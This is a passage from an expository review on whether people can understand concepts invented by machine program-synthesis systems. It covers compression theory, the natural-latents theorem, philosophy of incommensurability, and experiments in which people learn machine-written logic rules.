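A reader can find out what the primitives do by running them. Suppose `p1` tests whether a list is empty, `p2` is the number 0, `p3` adds two numbers, `p4` gives the first item of a list, and `p5` gives the remaining items. Then `fn_7` adds up a list of numbers. For [4, 1, 3], it calculates 4 + (1 + (3 + 0)), which is 8. A few trials could not prove that `p3` always adds, but in practice readers would not have to guess, because people supply the primitives and know their definitions.

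A reader could not work out what `k7` means in a comparable way. Its values might be 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its arrows lead only to other unnamed variables. It stands for the season because of a connection with the calendar, which is outside the model. Addition is part of the computation, so a reader can recognise it there. One commenter made a similar point about the Fourier transform, a standard operation that breaks a signal down into waves. A reader could recognise it in unfamiliar code and replace it with a ready-made version without knowing what the signal was.

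Biggerstaff and colleagues made an exception for programming concepts, which readers can identify largely from the code. Addition and the Fourier transform fall under that exception, but Wentworth's argument still applies to everything else that `fn_7` might stand for. The numbers in the list could be prices, rainfall measurements or ages. A total makes sense for prices and rainfall but seldom for ages, so a reader who does not know what the numbers represent cannot tell whether `fn_7` computes anything meaningful.

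The definition helps most with tracing. A program synthesis researcher who disagreed with Wentworth cited decision trees that other researchers had trained to imitate more complicated models. A decision tree reaches an answer through a series of simple questions, and he said that being able to follow a decision back through the tree counts as a victory over neural networks. Another commenter replied that if a tree imitated GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, people could trace any single decision but would struggle to predict what the tree would do in new circumstances without running it.

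A reader can understand a short rule and predict any single step without knowing how it behaves in the long run. The Collatz rule halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps to reach 1. The Collatz conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, but nobody has proved it.

In longer programs, the advantage in readability over a neural network becomes a matter of degree, since researchers can follow a network's arithmetic too. In a separate discussion, a critic pointed out that a network that does modular addition with Fourier terms is much harder to read than ordinary code for the same task. Byrnes thought this example was unrepresentative because the ordinary code has no unlabelled parameters. He proposed comparing an image classifier with 100 million weights to one written in 5 million lines of Python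 with a million nonsense variable names. He thought the Python would be only slightly easier to understand.

That may underrate the Python. Someone who understood one line every ten seconds would need about seven years of full-time work to read it all, and a team could divide that work. But this assumes that readers could understand each line separately. If most lines made sense only to someone who already understood thousands of others, dividing the work would help much less. The readability of a learned library therefore depends on how much of the rest a reader has to know to understand one function, as well as on the library's length.

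*Explaining* why a function works requires knowledge from outside its definition. One commenter described a crude tree detector that looks for green pixels. He considered it interpretable because anyone who reads its definition can foresee that it will fail on bare trees in winter. Wentworth disagreed, because reading it as a tree detector would be a mistake. The commenter used "interpretable" to mean that he could predict the detector's behaviour, whereas Wentworth used it to mean that the detector should correspond to something in the world.

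The example also depends on the reader knowing about winter. If the detector used an unfamiliar measurement instead of greenness, a reader would not know which conditions change that measurement, and so could not predict when the detector would fail or explain why it had worked until then.

### Whether inscrutability was inevitable

Byrnes returned to the subject in a 2025 forum post, *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, which questioned whether AI could have developed along more readable lines. He asked whether the programmers of a generally intelligent system would write facts such as "tires are usually black" directly into its source code. If not, the code must define a learning algorithm that picks up such facts. That algorithm might be simple and readable, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, and people cannot read what it learned.

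One commenter suggested that, although nobody could write out all the facts by hand, people might have hoped for an algorithm that stored what it learned as concepts in a known format, even if there were a billion of them. Library learning does this on a small scale. DreamCoder's functions all have the same format, and a reader can always tell where one ends and the next begins. But a known format does not give readers the concepts they lack, and a billion definitions would be too many for people to read.

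Other commenters thought that readable systems would lose out in practice. One recalled that in the 1990s, methods based on large numbers of numerical weights overtook hand-written rules in language processing and computer vision. He attributed this to the nature of the problems, where the input is a mass of numbers and many pieces of evidence must be weighed at once. Another cited a theorem by the AI researcher Shane Legg, which implies that a program able to learn to predict every sequence up to a certain complexity must be roughly that complex itself. But the theorem applies only to programs that can handle all such sequences. A system for a single domain may be much simpler, and how much simpler depends on the domain.

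Another contributor compared the problem with computer security, where engineers make complex software secure by restricting how they build it, because it is very hard to prove anything about an arbitrary program afterwards. His example was the Collatz conjecture, which concerns a tiny program and which nobody has managed to prove. Such restrictions can be useful even when nobody knows what a function stands for. For example, each time `fn_7` calls itself, it passes on a list one item shorter, so it must eventually stop for any finite list. A reader can prove this without knowing whether the list contains prices or ages. Byrnes objected to relying on such proofs, arguing that they cannot establish what an AI system will do in the real world because the real world is not part of the proof's formal system.

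## Theory on whether compression yields concepts that people can acquire

Restricting how a system builds its programs can guarantee that a function finishes running, but it does not determine which functions the system invents. In a domain nobody has described, the functions it invents depend on the tasks, the data and the language the system starts with. Theorists have studied how much the starting language matters, and whether different learners would arrive at the same concepts even so.

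### The same curves in two coordinate systems

There are two common ways to give the position of a point on a flat surface. Cartesian coordinates give its distance x to the right of a fixed origin and its distance y above it. Polar coordinates give its straight-line distance r from the origin and the angle θ of that line. Here is a circle of radius 3 around the origin, and a vertical line 3 units to the right of it, in both systems:

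```
          Cartesian                     polar
circle    (= (+ (* x x) (* y y)) 9)     (= r 3)
line      (= x 3)                       (= (* r (cos θ)) 3)
```

Not counting brackets, the circle takes 9 symbols in Cartesian coordinates and 3 in polar ones, while the line takes 3 and 6. So which curve is simpler depends on the language used to describe them. The position of the origin matters too. If the circle's centre moves 5 units to the right, its polar equation becomes r × (r − 10 cos θ) = −16, which has 10 symbols.

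Suppose a library-learning system that stores only exact repeats has to describe three circles of different sizes centered on the origin. In Cartesian coordinates, the three descriptions take 27 symbols and all contain `(+ (* x x) (* y y))`. Storing this fragment reduces the total to 16, so the system invents the squared distance from the origin. A system that starts with polar coordinates needs only 9 symbols and invents nothing, because distance is already one of its primitives. For three vertical lines, the Cartesian system invents nothing, while the polar system stores `(* r (cos θ))`, which is x, and reduces its total from 18 symbols to 13.

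Each system invents something close to what the other was given. A reader who knows trigonometry can recognise both inventions. In an unfamiliar domain, nobody would know which coordinates suit the subject, and a function in the library might only make up for a poor choice of primitives.

### The invariance theorem

There is a limit to how much the language can matter. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) credits the result to Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin, who found it independently in the 1960s. Let K_U(s) be the length of the shortest program that produces the data s in a general-purpose language U. For any two such languages U and V, there is a constant c such that, for all data s,

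|K_U(s) − K_V(s)| ≤ c

To see why, suppose someone writes an interpreter for V in U. Any program in V then runs in U with the interpreter placed in front of it. The interpreter's length does not depend on the program, so the shortest description in U is at most that much longer than the shortest in V. The same argument with an interpreter for U written in V proves the other half of the theorem.

In the example of the curves, the interpreter is a pair of definitions. A Cartesian system can define r in 8 symbols, as the square root of x² + y², and θ in 3, if it has a primitive that calculates an angle from x and y. With these definitions it can copy any polar description, so its best total never exceeds the polar total by more than 11 symbols. A difference of 11 symbols is negligible for a thousand curves, but for the three circles it allows a Cartesian total of 16 symbols and a polar total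 of 9.

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) treats the constant as irrelevant for long enough data. But learned libraries are often small, and *LT^2C^2* (2013) calls the choice of language "a fundamental problem" for short sequences. Kolmogorov supposed that reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. Even a hundred bits is a lot compared with the savings that decide what goes into a small library. In the calendar example, storing the list of thirty-day months saved about 38 bits in total.

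The theorem also does not identify a best language. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to build an otherwise ordinary language in which a very short program produces some chosen string. Anyone could make an arbitrary fragment "simple" in this way by adding it to the primitives. In a familiar subject, people would notice that the extra primitive was odd.

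The theorem also compares only lengths. Two systems can need almost the same number of symbols to encode a large body of data and still have different functions in their libraries. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that one library contains the concepts of the other, or concepts that people would have chosen.

### Green and grue

Fitting the data is not enough to settle which concepts are right, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated in 1955. Suppose that every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman defined "grue" to apply to things examined before a certain future date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore grue as well as green. The statements "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

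The obvious reply is that "grue" is more complicated, because its definition mentions a date. Goodman answered this with a companion word, "bleen", which applies to things examined before the date if they are blue, and to all other things if they are green. If `early` tests whether someone examined x before the date, the definitions are:

```
grue(x)  = (if (early x) (green x) (blue x))
green(x) = (if (early x) (grue x) (bleen x))
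```

Defining "grue" in terms of "green" and "blue" takes 7 symbols, and so does defining "green" in terms of "grue" and "bleen". Someone whose language started with "grue" and "bleen" would find "green" the complicated word. A preference for short descriptions favours "green" only if the starting language already contains it.

Goodman's solution was that people should prefer words with a better record of use in successful predictions, such as "green". He called such words entrenched. This is reasonable advice for emeralds but little use in an unfamiliar domain, where no word has a record yet.

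"Grue" is deliberately absurd, but ordinary data can also fit two concepts at once, as DreamCoder's time-like strings did. A reader could use the wrong concept successfully for a long time before noticing the mistake.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Goodman's example shows that strange concepts are possible but leaves open how often learners will acquire them. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that learners mostly will not. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, an essay on AI safety, explains the hypothesis as the claim that efficient abstractions are largely a feature of the world rather than of the mind that describes it. If so, different AI systems should converge on the same concepts, and these should make sense to people. The essay argues that in a novel domain, they would be the concepts people would have reached themselves.

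John Wentworth, who doubts that symbolic models are readable without labels, is more optimistic about the concepts underlying them. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) argues that babies must pick out most of the likely meanings of a word before they hear it, because they learn words from a handful of examples. The paper also cites signs that neural networks contain recognisable concepts and that different networks develop similar representations. But this evidence mostly concerns things that people already have words for. Many of the networks also learned from text and pictures that people made, which could explain some of the agreement.

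The paper's main contribution is a theorem about when two agents, Alice and Bob, are guaranteed to agree. Their models make exactly the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂. Each model explains the connection between the two sets with a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that models with identical predictions can have radically different internal structures, so Alice's variable might be unrelated to Bob's.

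Wentworth and Lorell show that this cannot happen if Alice's variable, Λ, meets two conditions. Once someone knows Λ, X₁ must carry no further information about X₂, and it must be possible to work out Λ from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone:

```
mediation:   P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)
redundancy:  Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)
```

They call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Their example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Measuring any reasonably large portion of the gas gives almost exactly the same temperature. Someone who already knows the temperature can learn almost nothing about the molecules in one portion from the detailed motion of the molecules in a distant one.

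The circles are an exact case. Suppose two points are picked independently and at random from one circle around the origin, whose radius is unknown. Either point determines the radius. Given the radius, knowing one point's angle doesn't help predict the other's. So the radius is a natural latent, and so is the squared radius that the Cartesian system invented. The two systems started with different primitives, but a reader who has either variable can calculate the other.

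### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that both of their latent variables satisfy mediation. Alice can then guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

One half of the proof shows that Bob's variable determines Alice's. In Bob's model, X₁ and X₂ are connected only through his variable, so it must contain all the information they share. That information includes Alice's variable, because it can be worked out from either X₁ or X₂ alone.

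The other half covers the case where Bob uses X₁ itself as his latent variable. He can do this because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. If Alice's variable has to be a function of Bob's even in this case, she must be able to calculate it from X₁ alone. By the same argument, she must also be able to calculate it from X₂ alone. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

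The translation may work in only one direction. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias flipped 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The more common side will nearly always be the same in both batches. The bias almost determines which side that is, leaving at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty by their calculation. But knowing that heads was more common is not enough to work out the bias. When two variables are both natural latents, each determines the other.

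Natural latents do not always exist. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are single flips of the coin. The bias still explains why they tend to agree, but nobody can work it out from one flip. No other variable works either, because the flips can come out in any combination. The only variable that each flip determines on its own is therefore a constant, which does not explain the agreement. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem does not establish how often an unfamiliar domain would resemble the gas rather than the two flips.

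The theorem's assumptions also exclude much of what makes a domain unfamiliar. Its guarantee does not cover people who use "green" and people who use "grue", because they make different predictions about future emeralds. Someone new to a domain may be unable to predict the observations at all, and may have no variable that explains how they are connected. The theorem compares Alice's concepts with those of Bob, who already has a complete model, while the reader of a machine's library may be trying to form a first concept.

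A library-learning system might not find natural latents even where they exist. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between the observations. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited capacity to use such variables often, but they present this as an intuition, not as part of the theorem. The description-length rule counts symbols in programs, and a fragment can recur there without explaining anything about the observations.

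### Why a translation may be impossible to learn

In the theorem, a function is any rule that gives one output for each input, however complicated the rule. A system could store the radius of a circle in encrypted form, always with the same key. The encrypted number would still satisfy both conditions, because anyone with the key can calculate it from either point and every radius has its own encrypted number. A function that translates it into the ordinary radius therefore exists, but if the encryption is strong, a person without the key could study examples for years without finding that function.

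No library-learning system has a reason to encrypt its concepts, but the example shows that a person may be unable to learn the connection between two variables even when one determines the other. Whether a person can learn it also depends on the number of examples, the length of the calculation, and what that person can remember and already knows. Wentworth and Lorell claim translatability only "in principle" and say that agents still have to work out which words refer to which latent variables.

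A written definition would make the encrypted radius easier to understand, because it would have to include the encryption procedure and the key. The reader could trace the calculation from the coordinates and might notice x² + y² along the way. A neural network would offer no such definition. But if the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, people have a better chance of understanding both neural networks and systems that write out their definitions.

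### Comparing descriptions with learned programs

*Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases* (Kumar, Correa and colleagues, 2022) compared the abstractions of a library-learning system with those in people's language. The experiment used boards of 4 by 4 tiles, each red or white. To find patterns that people consider natural, the researchers showed participants a board with one tile covered and asked which colour would make the board follow "a very simple rule". The next participant received the resulting board with a different tile covered. After many rounds, the researchers selected the 500 boards that came up most often.

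Other participants described these boards in enough detail for someone to reproduce them. DreamCoder wrote programs that drew the same boards by moving a pen, once with library learning and once with the primitives alone. Boards that people could describe briefly also tended to have short programs when DreamCoder had a library. Without a library, the correlation was not significant, and the two correlations differed significantly (p = 0.0034). One library function drew the shape that a participant had called a "U shape".

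Kumar and colleagues conclude that the abstractions in people's language overlap with those that DreamCoder learned. The U shape is a clear example of this overlap. The correlation by itself is weaker evidence because it shows that the same boards are easy to compress in both languages, which could happen even if the two languages used different concepts.

The test's design also made agreement more likely. The boards came from people's own idea of a simple pattern, and the researchers designed the primitives for drawing on a grid. They say that having to design primitives for each domain is an important limitation. They also had a second set of boards, which a neural network generated to have similar statistics, but they did not collect descriptions or programs for these. A library learned from those boards would have been closer to one learned in an unfamiliar domain.

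The second set did show that different learners can find different patterns easier. Kumar and colleagues trained another network on boards from the first set to uncover the red tiles and avoid the white ones. People did better on new boards of the human kind than on machine-made ones. The network did better on the machine-made boards, although it had never trained on them. The natural latents theorem assumes, among other things, that two learners agree in their predictions, and here people and the network did not.

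The researchers then gave the network the extra task of predicting a numerical summary of DreamCoder's program for each board. When the summaries came from library-learned programs, the network did better on the human boards, as people had. When they came from programs written in primitives, the difference was not significant. The summaries were activations from DreamCoder's own neural network, so the preference for human-like patterns could come from a neural representation as well as from written definitions.

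### Learning a vocabulary without translating it

The theorem about natural latents concerns translation, but people can sometimes learn concepts that they cannot translate. Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, distinguished learning a concept from translating it in his work on scientific revolutions. *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (Kuhn, 1983) recalls that he and Paul Feyerabend had each argued that words such as "force" and "mass" often change meaning from one theory to the next, so that the terms of one theory cannot all be defined in the vocabulary of the other. They called such theories incommensurable.

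In *The Road Since Structure*, his 1990 address to the Philosophy of Science Association, Kuhn uses "planet" as an example. Ptolemy counted the sun and moon as planets but not the Earth, while Copernicus counted the Earth but not the sun and moon. The two categories overlap, but neither includes the other. Kuhn thought that a language cannot contain names for two kinds of thing that overlap in this way, so a Copernican could not simply add Ptolemy's word to his own vocabulary.

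A historian can still learn to use Ptolemy's word correctly by reading old texts. Kuhn says this process produces "bilinguals, not translators". The drawback is that bilinguals must always remember which community's language they are speaking.

Sankey (1991), in *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding*, defends the distinction between translation, which relates two languages, and understanding, which relates a person to a language. Children learn their first language without having another to translate it into. Sankey also considers an objection by the philosopher Peter Achinstein, that students usually learn a new theory's terms from explanations in words they already know. He accepts that this often works but says it isn't guaranteed to. Where it fails, people have to learn the terms by using the theory.

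Davidson (1974) challenges the idea of untranslatable concepts in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*. He observes that Kuhn describes the science of the past very well in the language of the present. He also finds a paradox in comparing conceptual schemes to points of view. Different points of view make sense "only if there is a common coordinate system on which to plot them", but if schemes share such a system, they can be compared.

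Davidson's main argument concerns what could count as evidence. To call a scheme true but untranslatable, a person would need an idea of truth that did not depend on translation, and Davidson thinks nobody has one. A theory of truth for a foreign language has to state, in a language the theorist understands, the conditions under which each of its sentences is true.

Davidson is more tolerant of local failures of translation, which he accepts make sense when speakers agree about nearly everything else. If a friend points at a ketch and calls it a yawl, a listener can use that agreement to work out whether the friend has mistaken the boat or uses the word differently. But Davidson argues that no evidence can force a choice between calling such failures differences of concept and calling them differences of belief. Sankey replies that Kuhn's cases are local in this way. They involve the specialized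 vocabularies of theories, which scientists can discuss in the ordinary language they share.

An invented abstraction doesn't exactly match either side's examples. It is always defined in terms of the primitives, so a reader who understands them can translate it, whereas Kuhn thought some scientific terms could not be translated. The reader may still fail to grasp the concept if the translation is as long as the 32-call sorting program. If the primitives stand for unfamiliar quantities, the translation only gives the reader more unknown terms, and Davidson's method of interpretation may have too little common ground to start from.

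The reader would then have to learn the abstraction directly, as Kuhn's historian learns an old science. A library of functions has no community of speakers whose usage the reader could imitate, and no texts that apply its terms to the world. But the reader can test a guess about the abstraction by running the function, while a historian has no such test for a guess about what Ptolemy's astronomers meant.

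## Experiments with people reading and learning unfamiliar definitions

An experimenter can easily test whether someone understands a definition by asking them to apply it to new cases and counting how often they get it right. Few researchers have done this with definitions written by a machine, and most of them work in inductive logic programming, where the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three increasingly demanding criteria in 1988. His weak criterion requires only that a learning system improve with more data. His strong criterion also requires it to express what it has learned in symbols. His ultra-strong criterion requires it to teach people what it has learned, so that they do better than they would by studying the same data alone.

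Any system that outputs logical rules meets the strong criterion, but testing the ultra-strong criterion requires human participants. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) knew of no documented attempt to do so before their own in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. Cropper and Dumančić cite this work in a footnote to their claim that people can easily read logic programs, so the claim rests partly on how well some students handled a few short definitions.

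### Family relations without the family words

*How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?* (Schmid, Zeller and colleagues, 2017) measured comprehensibility as how accurately people apply a program to new cases after studying it briefly. The participants were 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück who had all taken a course in Prolog, a logic programming language. They saw a family tree and the definition of an unnamed relation, `p`. They then answered seven questions about it, such as whether `p` holds between two particular people, and suggested a name for it. The study used four definitions, which described a grandfather, a grandparent, a great-grandparent and an ancestor.

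Some students received definitions containing the words *father* and *mother*. For the others, the researchers replaced these words with `q1` and `q2`, and the names of the people in the tree with two-letter strings. This is the definition of a grandparent in both versions:

```
with family words                  without family words
p(X,Y)  if p1(X,Z) and p1(Z,Y)     p(X,Y)  if p1(X,Z) and p1(Z,Y)
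p1(X,Y) if father(X,Y)             p1(X,Y) if q1(X,Y)
p1(X,Y) if mother(X,Y)             p1(X,Y) if q2(X,Y)
```

Here `p1` is an invented relation that means "parent". Each student saw two of the four definitions written with `p1` and two written without it. The experiment also varied the names of the primitives, which is roughly like comparing familiar quantities with unfamiliar ones. It did not compare a named abstraction with an anonymous one, because the researchers never called `p1` *parent*.

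Schmid and colleagues report higher scores with the family words for all four relations, but the difference was statistically significant only for the grandfather relation (an estimated 1.55 questions out of 7, p = 0.03) and borderline for the great-grandparent relation (p = 0.069). Unexpectedly, the group that did best on the ancestor relation had neither the family words nor the invented relation. The words seem to matter less to experts. In a pilot study with 16 computer science students at Imperial College London who knew Prolog well, 13 answered every question correctly, and most could name the relations with or without the family words.

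A later review, *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019), adds that meaningful names did not consistently shorten the students' answer times. This is hard to check because neither the 2017 nor the 2018 paper gives separate times for the two conditions in its text. Schmid and colleagues did find that students who took longer tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.38), and that students took about five minutes on the first relation, including the naming. The published evidence that names helped is therefore about accuracy, and it is fairly weak.

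### Applying a definition without identifying it

The experiment provides more information about the link between identifying a relation and predicting its output. The table gives the average score out of 7 for students who named the relation correctly, named it wrongly or gave no name, with the number of students in brackets.

| Relation | Correct name | Wrong name | No name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6.68 (28) | 5.15 (46) | 4.75 (4) |
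| Grandparent | 6.56 (50) | 5.04 (23) | 3.40 (5) |
| Great-grandparent | 6.76 (54) | 5.78 (18) | 3.00 (6) |
| Ancestor | 5.75 (32) | 3.08 (39) | 2.86 (7) |

Someone who guessed every answer would score about 3, since five of the questions have two possible answers and the other two have four. Most students misnamed the grandfather relation but still scored well above 3, so they could follow the rules well enough to predict many of the outputs. Wrong names were often too narrow, such as "grandson" or "grandfather" for the grandparent relation.

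Participants who gave the ancestor relation a wrong name did no better than guessing, so even a short definition can evidently be hard to make predictions from. This one has only four short rules, but one of them refers back to `p` itself, so a reader has to apply it repeatedly to get from a person to a distant ancestor.

Students who found the right name scored higher on every relation, but finding the name may not have helped them. Muggleton and colleagues point out that students could instead have recognised the relation because they could answer the questions. Asking students to think of a name before answering did not generally raise their scores, but some of the Imperial students wrote names on their papers first without being asked, perhaps because they found it useful.

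The experiment also allows a test of whether shorter definitions are easier to use. Without the invented relation, the great-grandparent definition needs eight rules, one for each combination of mothers and fathers. The invented relation shortens the definition to three rules and reduces its length from 96 symbols to 24, counting every occurrence of a relation or variable. The shorter version improved scores only for students who had no family words and answered the questions before naming the relation, and even their improvement was borderline (p = 0.09).

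Fürnkranz and colleagues still think that invented relations should make rules easier to follow. Their example is a test of whether an even number of five yes-or-no values are "yes". A flat list of rules needs 16 rules with five conditions each. With three invented relations, it takes eight rules with two conditions each, beginning with these:

```
parity45  if x4 and x5
parity45  if not x4 and not x5
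parity345 if x3 and not parity45
parity345 if not x3 and parity45
```

The first relation holds when the last two values are the same, and each later relation includes one more value. This looks easier to read than 16 separate combinations, but Fürnkranz and colleagues knew of no psychological research confirming that it is.

Most students who saw only `q1` and `q2` instead of family words still used family terms to name the relations, so removing the words did not make the domain unfamiliar. Family trees are a standard example in Prolog courses, and the students may have seen similar rules before. A few gave more abstract answers, such as "X and Y are connected via an internode", which correctly describes the structure of the grandparent relation but not what it stands for. That may be the best a reader could do if the relation really had no name.

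Schmid and colleagues acknowledge that their participants probably knew all the relations already, and they leave testing unfamiliar definitions to future work. The relations also have unusually clear meanings. `p1` corresponds exactly to an everyday word, whereas traditional methods of predicate invention often produced relations with no clear meaning, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026).

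### A fictitious chemistry

In a second experiment, Muggleton and colleagues tested 43 students from the same university on a relation labelled "exothermic" in a fictitious chemistry. A group of 22 first saw observations about made-up substances, with examples of when the relation did and did not hold. They tried to work out the rule and answered seven questions. They then saw rules that the logic-learning system Metagol had learned from the examples, and answered seven similar questions. The other 21 students did an unrelated task and then saw Metagol's rules.

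Only one student in the first group found the correct rule. The remaining 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 before they saw Metagol's rules and 5.24 afterwards. Some of this gain could come from practice, but probably not most of it, because the students who had seen the rules from the start averaged 4.33 on their first attempt, which was not statistically significantly different from 5.24.

Muggleton and colleagues call this the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. They conclude that some relations are hard for people to discover but easy to understand once someone states them. If this is true in general, people could use a machine's discoveries in unfamiliar domains without being able to make those discoveries themselves. The experiment may overstate how hard the discovery was, though, because nine of the 22 students did not try to write a rule and the whole experiment took about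 20 minutes.

The subject matter was unfamiliar only on the surface. The researchers had recast the anonymous family tree from the first experiment as chemistry, so "exothermic" was the grandparent relation under another name. Metagol's definition had four rules, the number needed to define grandparent without an invented relation. The students therefore had to follow a connection through one intermediate substance, but they did not have to learn an abstraction the machine had invented.

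The experiment measured prediction. Nobody asked the students what the relation stood for or why it held, and these questions had no answers because the chemistry was fictitious. Inventing a domain ensures that no participant has prior knowledge of it, but it also removes whatever might explain the domain's regularities. Such experiments can measure how well people follow unfamiliar definitions, but they are poorly suited to testing whether people would come to understand the subject.

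### An explanation that left players worse off

Learning from a machine can also go badly, as Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) found in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*. Their system, MIPlain, learned to win at noughts and crosses, also known as tic-tac-toe. It started with rules for making a move and recognising a win, and a primitive that counts a player's pairs. A pair is two of the player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. For positions that X can win in two moves, MIPlain learned this strategy:

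```
win_2(A,B) if move(A,B) and win_2_1(B)
win_2_1(B) if number_of_pairs(B,x,2) and number_of_pairs(B,o,0)
```

In other words, X should move from position A to a position B where X has two pairs and O has none. O can block only one pair, so X completes the other. `win_2_1` is an invented relation, but players already call this kind of double threat a fork.

The strategy for winning in three moves builds on this one. X first makes a single pair, which O has to block, and must then be able to win in two moves from the new position. If every invented relation is written out in full, this strategy takes seven rules.

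The researchers first tried to teach these strategies to university students, German schoolchildren and people recruited online, but the explanations had no consistent effect. Many adults already played well, and the schoolchildren found the amount of information overwhelming. The researchers then disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game. Players take territories, each marked with one or more resources, on three islands, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The possible moves and wins correspond exactly to those of the original game, but few players would notice.

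Ai and colleagues recruited 90 people online, selected 58 whose initial scores were neither very high nor very low, and divided them at random into two groups of 29. Both groups learned what a pair is and practised on nine positions with the correct answers. One group also received explanations in words and pictures, translated by the researchers from MIPlain's rules. The explanations improved that group's later performance on wins in two moves (p = 0.028), made no difference on wins in one move, and lowered performance on wins in three moves (p = 0.005). The researchers conclude that a machine's explanation can leave people worse off than studying the examples alone.

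The researchers also asked 30 of the online participants to describe the strategy behind some of their moves. They counted an answer as high quality if it described every part of the rule unambiguously and in order, or explained why the move worked. For two-move wins, 2 of 37 answers met this standard in the group that had seen explanations, compared with 1 of 33 in the other group. No answer about three-move wins met it. The researchers mostly asked about moves that a player had got wrong or hesitated over, which made good answers less likely. Still, the explanations apparently improved people's play on two-move wins without enabling many of them to state the rule.

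Ai and colleagues list improved written answers as a confirmed benefit of explanations for two-move wins. In the online sample, the improvement was a single extra good answer. The difference was larger in a sample of University of Bamberg students, where 9 of 23 answers were good among those who had explanations and 1 of 9 among those who did not, but this sample had only 13 students.

### How large a rule people can take in

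To account for these results, Ai and colleagues propose that explanations help only within a "cognitive window", which has one limit for learning a strategy and another for applying it. The first depends on how many different strategies someone could build from the same ingredients. With n rules, m templates for a rule, p primitives and at most j conditions in each rule, they put the number at

mⁿ × p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

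MIPlain had four templates with at most two conditions each, and two relevant primitives, one for moving and one for counting pairs. This gives 4ⁿ × 2³ⁿ, or 32ⁿ, possible strategies with n rules, so each extra rule multiplies the number by 32. Two rules give 1,024 strategies, four give about a million, and seven, the number of rules in the three-move strategy, give about 34 billion.

Ai and colleagues estimated from the written answers that the online participants could cope with about two rules and the students with about four. The three-move strategy exceeds both limits, which is consistent with the harm it did. But they estimated the limits partly from answers about that strategy, so the match is not independent confirmation. The formula also assumes that people learn a rule by searching through the possible ones, which is less obviously true when an explanation tells them the rule directly.

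The second limit is the effort of using a rule. Ai and colleagues add up the symbols a person must process to apply it, and compare the total with the effort of solving the problem using the fewest possible primitives. An explanation should help only if it saves enough effort. For a one-move win, an explanation saves none, because the player only has to spot a line to complete. For a two-move win, counting pairs is easier than imagining all of the opponent's replies.

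This saving depends on `number_of_pairs`, which the researchers had given to the system and taught to every participant. A related system that was not given this primitive learned a strategy that requires the player to look ahead to each reply. The concept that made MIPlain's explanation useful came from people. In an unfamiliar domain, a machine would have to invent such a shortcut, and people would have to learn it before any rule that used it could help them.

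### Teaching the parts first

A library has a natural teaching order, since each function depends on simpler ones. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tested whether the order matters by teaching merge sort to people without a programming background. Merge sort repeatedly combines short sorted lists into longer ones. Participants compared the weights of pieces of fruit on a balance. They learned either to merge two sorted groups and then to sort a whole group, or the same skills in the opposite order.

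Participants understood the material better when they learned merging before sorting, and some rediscovered the strategy of dividing a problem into smaller ones. Those who also received explanations derived from machine-learned rules adapted their methods and performed better. This suggests that readers of a layered library might manage a complicated function if they learned its parts first. But the parts here were merging and sorting, and most people already understand putting things in order of weight. A part with no recognisable purpose would probably be harder to remember and build on.

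Explanations that read well may not help people learn. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) used language models to turn learned logic programs into explanations in ordinary language. These explanations received higher ratings than ones written from templates or by a language model prompted directly. In a trial with people, however, they gave no advantage over learning without help. The system used language models to score candidate explanations, and a good score evidently did not ensure that a person would learn anything.

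### The cost of a new concept

Isaac Lage, Menaka Narayanan and colleagues removed prior knowledge differently in experiments published in 2018 and 2019. They gave participants sets of rules and told them that a machine had learned about an alien's tastes in food or its response to medicines, so they could not draw on what they knew about human diets or diseases. The researchers varied the length of the rules, how often the same terms recurred, and how many new concepts the rules defined.

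Newly defined concepts affected people's performance more than repeated terms did, mainly by slowing them down. Participants had to look up or remember each new concept before they could apply a rule that used it. This complicates the idea that a library makes programs easier to read, because a new function may lower the description length but also gives the reader one more thing to learn. Learning the function is worthwhile if the reader will meet it many times, but a short experiment with a few rules gives participants little chance to make up the time they spent learning it.

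The alien setting is closer to an unfamiliar domain than the family trees are, because its regularities were new to the participants. But the basic terms were ordinary words, and the new concepts were combinations of them. The experiment did not test the harder case, in which readers also do not know what the basic measurements mean.

### Names in ordinary programs

Programmers routinely read functions that somebody else wrote. *Code Beacons and the Cognitive Anchors of Code Comprehension* summarises a 2006 study by Dawn Lawrie and colleagues that tested how well programmers understood code when its names were full words, abbreviations or single letters. Experienced programmers understood code about as well with standard abbreviations, such as `cnt` for *count*, as with full words. Single-letter names made comprehension significantly worse.

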